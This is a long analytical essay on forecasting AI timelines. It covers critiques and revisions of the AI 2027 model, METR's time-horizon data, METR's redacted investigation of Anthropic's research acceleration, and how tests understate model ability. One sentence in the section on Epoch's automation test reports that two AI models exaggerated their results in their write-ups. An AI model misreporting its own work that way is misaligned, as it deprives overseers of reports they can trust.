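titotal also checked the model against the past. The forecasters had estimated that AI assistance was making AI research about 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be. When titotal ran their formula back to 2022, it gave a factor of about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress on algorithms 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

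The forecasters traced this to a bug. They had meant to interpolate the amount by which the factor exceeds 1, but the code interpolated the factor itself. Halfway between a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 at SC, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), about 3.1, whereas the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), about 1.9. The code therefore overstated how much AI would help before SC, and fixing it made the median date for SC nine months later.

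With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched METR's past measurements much better, and the exponential curve matched the earliest ones worse. The forecasters gave this result little weight. They had not run the test before publishing, and they called the good fit largely luck.

titotal's objection about the data is harder to repair. METR's trend then consisted of eleven points. Through those points titotal drew two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and could barely tell their fits apart. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which points to trust, and got dates for SC ranging from less than a year away to never. *AI 2027*'s model had at least nine adjustable numbers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time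 horizon, had used a plain exponential, and titotal thought the data could support nothing more elaborate.

The forecasters agreed that many curves fit. They defended their model as better than intuition alone, and pointed out that people can't avoid acting on some forecast. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AI has in effect assumed that AGI is far away. This is a good reason to publish a rough model, but not to prefer one curve over another.

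### Presentation and concessions

Some critics objected to how the group had presented its work. The *AI 2027* website showed a rising curve alongside METR's measurements, and members of the group shared versions of it when new models came out, as weak evidence for their forecast. But the timelines model had not produced that curve. The graph's caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling where the model used 10%, and the graph left out the two oldest AI systems and showed one system's horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15. The forecasters later found that a coding error had distorted the curve further. They apologised, but noted that the curve showed longer horizons for 2025 than their model's central path. New results would have looked like stronger support for the forecast if they had plotted that path instead.

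The second version of the model began with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters themselves chose the dates that the simulation used for when AI would match the best human score. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which might lead a reader to think the fit determined those dates. The forecasters said that the curve had informed their choices, that adjusting a fit by judgement is legitimate, and that they should have explained this better.

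The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Repairs to the model, along with a few smaller improvements by the forecasters, moved Lifland's median for SC in the simpler version by more than two years, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. During this period, *AI 2027* could still be defended as a possibility, but its model could not be defended as a precise guide.

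### Could the data separate the curves?

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that it was unreasonable to assign more than about 5% probability to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements, leaving aside any speed-up from AI doing AI research. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters mostly agreed about the measurements, saying that current evidence hardly distinguishes superexponential from exponential growth and that the group believed in superexponential growth mainly because of conceptual arguments.

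The worked example shows why measurements do so little to settle which curve is right. Six months after November 2026, the exponential reaches 86 hours and the superexponential reaches 90. After a year they reach 272 and 389 hours. The gap becomes very large only after two years, when they reach about 2,700 and 37,000 hours.

METR's measurement errors can be much larger than the early gaps between the two curves. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose a measurement a year from now has errors of that size, normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, and lands exactly on the superexponential's 389 hours. The likelihood ratio in favour of the superexponential would be only about 1.2, enough to raise someone's probability for that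 curve from 50% to 54%. After two years, a result exactly on the superexponential would give a ratio of more than 3,000, but by then the horizon would have passed a working year on either curve.

METR's newer and longer tasks should reduce the errors, and results for several models would be stronger evidence than a result for one. But the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows today's doubling time exactly, which makes the curves look easier to tell apart than they are.

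For the next year or so, people's beliefs about the curve will depend mostly on their priors. In the worked example, only the superexponential curve passes 100 working years before the end of 2029. If the two curves are the only candidates, the probability of passing that mark by then equals the weight on the superexponential. That is 5% for someone at Hilton's limit and 45% for someone with the original *AI 2027* weight, even if they agree about every measurement so far.

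### Why horizons might grow superexponentially

One conceptual argument holds that the horizon can't keep growing exponentially if a company could build, with a finite amount of effective compute, an AI that outperforms people at software tasks of every length. Such an AI would seem to have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, whereas an exponential curve stays finite at any finite amount of compute.

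The forecasters acknowledged a gap in this argument in their original write-up. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length and still succeed less than half the time on very long tasks, which would make its horizon finite.

The forecasters later said they still thought an infinite horizon more likely, because task length is measured in human time. A task that takes a person ten years isn't necessarily out of reach for an AI just because it has many steps. A programmer who could work a hundred times faster and make a hundred independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, but would also have to recognise the successful attempt.

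Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, the argument doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend. Growth could stay almost exponential until shortly before that point. The forecasters thought such a sudden change unlikely, but they had no measurement to rule it out.

Their other main argument is that later doublings should be easier because they depend more on skills that carry over between projects. Going from a one-minute horizon to two minutes mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned these skills for one long project can use them in another. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from one month to two takes about 60% as long as going from one day to two.

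titotal doubted this even for people, and more so for language models, which learn from huge numbers of examples. Tutorials for week-long programming jobs are plentiful, but there are far fewer worked examples of year-long ones. Hilton was also sceptical that a few general skills let people carry out projects of any length.

Lifland tried to check the curve against experience by estimating how hard each doubling would be, without looking at what the estimates implied for the model. By those estimates, the curve bent too early, because Lifland expected substantial acceleration to begin only at task lengths between weeks and months. The group tried other formulas but found none that fit better and was as simple, so it kept the old one and lowered the central reduction to 8%. The shape of the curve therefore depends a good deal on one person's sense of how coding projects differ.

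The group dropped two other arguments, or came to rely on them less. It had claimed that companies were releasing models sooner after training, and that correcting for this would make growth look more superexponential. titotal showed that the correction would tend to do the opposite. If older models had waited longer for release, more time had passed between training the old and new models than between releasing them, so progress had been slower than it looked.

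The group had also cited a recent acceleration, from a seven-month doubling time over 2019–2025 to 3.5 months over 2024–2025. Kokotajlo later leaned towards a different explanation, that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some on which nobody expected superexponential growth.

Lewis argues that whether AI seems to be improving exponentially depends on what is plotted on the vertical axis. The *AI 2027* forecasters accept a version of this. Their best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, while the time horizon grows superexponentially over the same models. The claim that progress is superexponential is therefore about progress measured in human working hours, and it needn't hold on another scale.

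### What counts as arrival

Choosing a threshold can matter as much as choosing a curve. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for AC or whether AC would require a 100-year horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches the second threshold three years after the first.

The required success rate matters too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon on METR's older task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The gap is about 3.4 doublings, or a year of progress at the current pace. The 50% horizon may be the relevant one if a quick test reveals which of an AI's programs fail, but even 80% may be too low if someone has to find each failure by hand.

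A company also needs AI that can do the company's own work, which is messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares two sets of time horizons at 80% success, one inferred from benchmark scores and the other from inside AI companies. The internal horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If AC required a given horizon on company work and the gap stayed that size, an exponential forecast based on METR's tasks would predict AC 18 or 19 months too early.

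The commentary argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest otherwise. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Under METR's success formula, those gains imply between 1.5 and 3 doublings of the horizon in seven months, compared with about two at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that AI may be improving at similar rates on the benchmark and on OpenAI's internal tasks, from very different starting levels.

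One horizon can't describe all of a company's work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. If a milestone requires the kind of judgement needed to design useful evaluations, there may be no horizon on automatically checkable tasks long enough to guarantee it.

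Revenue is another trend that forecasters can extend to a threshold. The AI Futures Project estimated in December 2025 that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth rate held, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI, and every earlier technology industry that grew quickly eventually levelled off.

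*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presented the group's new model, estimates how far to extend these lines using the rule of thumb that Davidson criticised. Under that rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. METR's trend began in 2019, so as of December 2025 the rule would extend it to about 2032. The group doesn't treat this as a firm limit, since some of its simulations run past 2050.

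### New data and new judgement in the revisions

The December 2025 model gave dates for full coding automation about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model. With Lifland's central inputs, SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group broke down this five-year shift roughly as follows.

| Change | Effect on SC | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than expected | 0.6 years later | New data |
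| Other revised inputs, mostly about horizon growth | 0.4 years later | Judgement |
| AI gives less help to research before SC | 2 years later | Corrected and revised model |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year later | New projections |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year later | Added to the model |

New test results account for only about an eighth of the change. That part left out some favourable evidence, because Opus 4.5 did much better at 50% success than at 80%. The two-year item includes the interpolation bug and a subtler mistake. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress would stay twice as fast permanently, although further improvements usually get harder to find.

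When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with an exponential and kept the other inputs fixed, the new model's date for AC moved from 2029 to 2034. With a faster doubling time of about four months, the exponential gave 2030. Rejecting superexponential growth therefore delays the forecast by five years, or by only one if the recent faster pace continues.

By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved in the other direction. Lifland's median for AC went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both had used a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for AC from three years to one.

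The forecasters shortened their doubling times partly because Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had all continued the fast trend. METR had also revised its task suite, which made the trend steeper, and the forecasters had re-examined the older results. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned at the time that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, because the figure for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months has since supported the forecasters' revision.

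Kokotajlo lowered the requirement by judgement because Opus 4.6 was so impressive, but no measurement linked a one-year horizon to AC. The model's release thus affected the forecast twice, by steepening the trend and by lowering the horizon it had to reach. This would be double counting if the model was impressive because of its long horizon, but using a model can also reveal strengths that its horizon doesn't measure.

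A simplified calculation suggests how much each change shortened the forecast. If the 80% horizon started at one hour and grew exponentially, doubling every 5.5 months, it would reach three working years in 69 months. Shortening the doubling time to four months cuts that to 50 months, and then lowering the requirement to one working year cuts it to 44. In the opposite order, the lower requirement saves nine months and the faster doubling saves sixteen. The group's full model includes superexponential growth and help from AI, so its dates moved by less. In the simplified version, a reader who accepts the faster trend but still thinks AC needs a three-year horizon would add about six months to the forecast.

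## Evidence that outsiders cannot see: undisclosed methods and unreleased models

The forecasts so far extend trends through models that outsiders can test. AI companies also have models they haven't released, training methods they haven't described, and internal measurements they publish selectively. This matters for milestones such as AC and SAR, which depend on what a company can do with its own best AI.

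Suppose a company's best internal model is always four months ahead of the best public one. A forecast based on public data will then be four months late, but its growth rate will be correct. A changing lag also distorts the estimated growth rate. If the lag grows from two months to five over a year, public models advance by only nine months' worth of internal progress in that year, and an outsider underestimates the pace by a quarter.

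Release dates can also make steady progress look like a jump. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Over eight months of progress in two* used the model's ECI score to estimate a 50% time horizon of 87 hours. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the estimate implied nearly three doublings in two months. But outsiders couldn't tell how much of that progress Anthropic had already made when it released Opus 4.6. The estimate may also have been too high, since Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of at most 27 hours for public models in November, on newer and harder tasks.

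An undisclosed method can change the pace of AI progress. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI outlined the approach but did not disclose the details. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* later examined four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. Two straight lines fit the data on those three measures best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Anyone who extended the public trend in August 2024 would have missed both the higher starting point and the faster improvement.

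A one-off jump in progress shortens a forecast by a fixed amount, while a faster pace shortens it in proportion to the time remaining. If a milestone is 24 months away at the old pace, a jump worth six months of progress leaves 18 months to go, while doubling the pace leaves 12. If the milestone is ten years away, the same jump still shortens the forecast by six months, but doubling the pace shortens it by five years.

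### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In 2026 four METR researchers got an unusually close look at AI research inside Anthropic, which they studied from 12 August to 29 October. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon limit it.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training efficiency, figures on computing power and staffing, internal surveys, and data on code and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. According to METR's description, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it was too sensitive.

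METR had reasons to expect little acceleration. According to its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power. For overall progress to speed up markedly, something else would have to grow very fast.

The main public evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up comes from the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

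METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval from the fit to benchmark scores, because the fit doesn't account for all the uncertainty about what the scores mean.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which METR's report calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of about 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the document that describes a model and its tests). Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

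The unreleased internal models also affected the shape of the trend. As thezvi points out, someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models made that argument hard to defend. Outsiders therefore somewhat underestimated the acceleration and had a plausible but mistaken explanation for it, which would have led them to forecast later dates.

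### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", though other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training.

If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. This differs from the 1.7 in the Haiku system card, which was the total acceleration from all causes. At the ends of METR's range, a total of 1.3 would imply an AI factor of 1.24, and a total of 3 would imply 2.6. All three AI factors depend on the 80% estimate, which METR considered very uncertain.

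Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because faster individuals don't speed up a company by the same factor. For example, research needs computing power for experiments, and a programmer who finishes early may still have to wait for results.

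METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR also said that AI mostly assisted researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

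METR lists reasons its estimate could be too low or too high. It might be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, or because the AECI has sometimes understated real-world effects. It might be too high because the index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR measured for that period, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

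### Learning from redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could publish its overall conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of its analysis of bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a coherent reason for withholding a training method but a weaker one for withholding summary figures, such as how much each cause contributes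 to progress, though an outsider can't tell how much those figures would give away. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

Readers can't update on evidence they haven't seen. They can only update on the fact that METR saw it and concluded that progress had roughly doubled. The likelihood ratio for a reader is therefore

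P(METR concludes this | progress doubled) ÷ P(METR concludes this | it did not)

Suppose METR would reach this conclusion 80% of the time if progress had doubled and 8% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 10. If a reader thinks METR would wrongly reach this conclusion 5% of the time when progress had not doubled, the ratio for that reader cannot exceed 20, even if the hidden evidence would give a ratio of 1,000 to someone who could read it.

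METR's reliability therefore matters more than it would for a report with open data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time. But METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR disclosed the offer and now requires recusal in such cases.

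Even if METR is careful and honest, it could have misread the hidden evidence. Much of that evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and METR's own researchers disagreed about it. Outsiders have no way to find such a mistake.

### The AI Futures Project's response

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The project calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

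The AI Futures Project had issued its previous forecasts less than three months earlier. It said then that its model and evidence had noticeably improved and that it felt somewhat more confident. Yet even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November.

Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. All the forecasters now thought 2027 likely and supported this with several calculations.

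| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
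| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes software progress alone can become self-sustaining | During 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. Several rely on Anthropic's internal data or METR's interpretation of it, so a mistake in either would shift several of the dates together. The forecasters also recognised weaknesses in individual methods. For example, they thought staff might be overestimating their own gains and that most of the simple extrapolations left out the further acceleration automation would bring.

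The last method is a simple form of Bayes' rule. The forecasters ran the model many times with different inputs and discarded every run that disagreed with the evidence. Only a small fraction of the runs remained, and these used combinations of inputs that the forecasters had thought unlikely. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. When the forecasters also required that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later.

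Such a surprising result could mean that some inputs were wrong or that the model itself was. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. They did infer that each additional ECI point must recently have been speeding up software research more than earlier points had. Until they know why their August model failed, dates from a filtered version of it deserve less trust than the simpler extrapolations.

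### How strong was the evidence?

A probability of 4% means odds of 1 to 24. If METR's report was 10 times as likely with a large AI-driven acceleration as without one, the odds rise to 10 to 24, a probability of 29%. If it was 24 times as likely, the probability rises to 50%, and if it was 50 times as likely, to 68%. The table adds two other starting probabilities.

| Probability before the report | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 24 | Ratio of 50 |
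|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 20% | 34% |
| 4% | 29% | 50% | 68% |
| 15% | 64% | 81% | 90% |

Believing that the acceleration is real also isn't enough to forecast SAR in 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance in 2027 if the acceleration is real and a 20% chance if it is not. To put SAR above 50% overall, the forecaster has to be more than 60% sure that the acceleration is real. If the forecaster starts out 4% sure, that requires evidence with a likelihood ratio above 36.

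METR's stated uncertainty suggests a smaller ratio. A simple comparison considers only two possibilities, that Anthropic's overall pace had doubled or that it had risen by a factor of 1.2. METR attached no probability to its range of 1.3 to 3. If the range is an 80% interval, with errors distributed normally on a logarithmic scale, the report is only about 3 times as likely under doubling as under the smaller increase, which would raise the probability of doubling from 4% to 12%. If it is a 95% interval, the ratio is about 18 and the probability rises to 42%.

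These ratios may be somewhat low, because METR's range already includes its researchers' initial scepticism, and a reader who adds more scepticism counts it twice. On the other hand, the ratios are for the total acceleration and don't account for doubt about how much of it came from AI. METR's report is substantial evidence, but it would probably not persuade someone who firmly believed the 4% figure.

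The forecasters probably didn't believe it that firmly. The 4% came from their model and was not an all-things-considered forecast, and they say other evidence also influenced them. By late September, about five weeks after the August forecasts, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who took that estimate seriously would have had a prior well above 4% when METR's report came out. A prior of 15%, for example, rises to 64% with a likelihood ratio of only 10.

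So the revision was large both because the report was strong evidence and because the model had been too confident. Others were surprised too. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times in 2026.

### Should outsiders have believed the companies?

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks most people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because AI companies had already been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their work. He asks why anyone needed METR staff to confirm this, and what else they had expected METR to find.

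The companies had said a good deal. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

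Some outsiders drew conclusions from such figures. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold increase in code to argue that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The argument assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagreed, and Anthropic had said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Doubling researchers' output would also not double the pace of progress if progress depends on computing power as well.

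Many other outsiders discounted the companies' figures, often for good reasons. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, discusses a report in which heavy users at Anthropic put their productivity gain at a median of 2 times and a mean above 3, and includes a disbelieving reply that cites METR's earlier finding that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. When Anthropic published an average of 4 times in April 2026, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

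Companies also have an interest in how such claims are received. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more for a company whose research is accelerating. Suppose a company would report large productivity gains 90% of the time if AI was greatly speeding up its progress, and 60% of the time if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a probability of 4% to only 6%. Five independent statements of this kind would raise it to 24%, but statements by the same company are not independent, because they come from the same staff with the same motives.

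Commercial interest doesn't always favour exaggeration, because rapid acceleration can trigger safety commitments and attract regulators. ETV Bharat reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." An outsider who discounted everything Anthropic published would have adjusted their estimate in the wrong direction.

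Thezvi's objection is therefore partly right. Outsiders had little reason to treat a quick poll of enthusiastic users as a measurement. They had more reason to act on the Opus 5.5 estimate of at least 1.5 times, because it was a specific claim about overall progress that later evidence could contradict. But the objection understates what METR added. Its researchers could check the companies' claims against internal scores, and if progress had not sped up, their finding would have been evidence against acceleration. Even thezvi, who had already accepted the acceleration, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

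### Helping with research and inventing new methods

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, gives reason for caution about the step from acceleration to SAR. Epoch asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

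This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because an AI that can't invent a good training method may still save researchers a lot of time on code and experiments. The test is more directly relevant to SAR, which would have to replace human researchers and so find good ideas itself. A forecaster can accept that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold and still doubt that SAR is a year away.

Epoch's test covers only one research problem, and Epoch couldn't use the unreleased models that METR learned about. But evidence from inside OpenAI supports the same conclusion. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's November report, says that staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some specialists in pretraining (the initial stage, when a model learns from a huge body of data) had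 developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. AI may therefore be starting to contribute ideas, but people still supply most of them.

### How far one company's data apply to others

METR studied only Anthropic, and OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller acceleration. OpenAI's best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, while Epoch AI estimated 14 points a year since late 2024 for the best models from all companies. Progress at OpenAI was therefore about 1.2 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times at Anthropic. Mother Jones describes OpenAI's data as richer than METR's public report, though OpenAI chose and published the data itself.

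The two ratios are not directly comparable. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's earlier progress, from March 2024 to October 2025, while the OpenAI comparison compares one company with the whole field. By late 2024 the field's pace already included some of the boost from reasoning models, and a faster baseline makes any later acceleration look smaller. OpenAI also cautions that its models score higher on its own version of the index than on Epoch's.

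*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that Anthropic may also have been catching up. If the best models in the field improve by 14 points a year, a company that matches that pace one year but ends it 7 points behind must gain 21 points the next year to draw level. Its progress would then be 1.5 times as fast as the year before, although the field had not accelerated. The commentary also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

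For some forecasts, though, Anthropic doesn't have to be typical. The first SAR will arrive when any one company builds it, so a forecaster predicting that date should focus mainly on the fastest company. If three companies each had an independent 20% chance of building SAR in 2027, there would be a 49% chance that at least one would succeed. The real chances are correlated, because the companies use similar chips and methods and draw on the same published research. If success at one company made success at the others very likely, the combined chance would be closer to 20%.

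Further results from Anthropic should help test the catch-up explanation. Its Claude Fable 5.2 now shares the top of the public ECI with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so Anthropic has little left to gain by catching up with public models. If the company keeps improving at nearly twice its old pace through 2027, catching up can't explain that pace. If it slows to the roughly 16 points a year that OpenAI reports, part of the acceleration METR measured was probably temporary.

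## The elicitation gap: when tests understate what a model can do

Outsiders can underestimate released models as well as secret ones, because nobody knows a model's full ability even when anyone can use it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or tuning, or with more computation.

The gap is also easy to confuse with later progress. Suppose a model scores 40% in January and 60% in June, after someone writes better software for running it. If testers could have written that software in January, the January score was 20 points too low. But if the software relies on an idea that nobody had until May, some of the rise is real progress. A forecaster who adds 20 points to the January score and then extends a trend that includes the rise to 60% counts the same improvement twice.

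### Improving a finished model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its main training. It groups them into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that lets a model work in steps and feeds the results back to it), choosing among several candidate solutions, and generating data for further training.

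These techniques help with different tasks, so the paper compared them by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. If training compute grew fourfold a year, fivefold and twentyfold increases would take about 14 and 26 months. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

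The review used only existing results. The gains it reports don't simply multiply when techniques are combined, since two techniques may correct the same mistakes. Companies have also since trained their models to use some of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, so a forecaster can't add the gains from 2023 to a score from 2026.

### Scaffolds

Recent measurements of scaffold effects disagree. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web searches, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each model worked in three scaffolds. One was a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one made the model write a full plan before starting.

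On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's varied by 6. The strongest of the three Anthropic models depended most on its scaffold, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on theirs. The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software fault may have spoiled, and including them halves it. One of the three scaffolds, a simple loop, also had somewhat different tools from the other two, so the loop itself may not explain the whole difference.

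METR found no evidence that Claude Code or Codex lengthens the time horizons it measures. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into these coding tools, and some readers suspected that METR's plainer scaffolds were holding the models back. For *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR reran its tasks with the companies' tools and repeatedly resampled the results. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 beat METR's scaffold in about half of the resamples, and Codex with GPT-5 did so in only 14.5%. One possible reason is that people usually check in on these tools as they work, but the tests had no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering the user further help.

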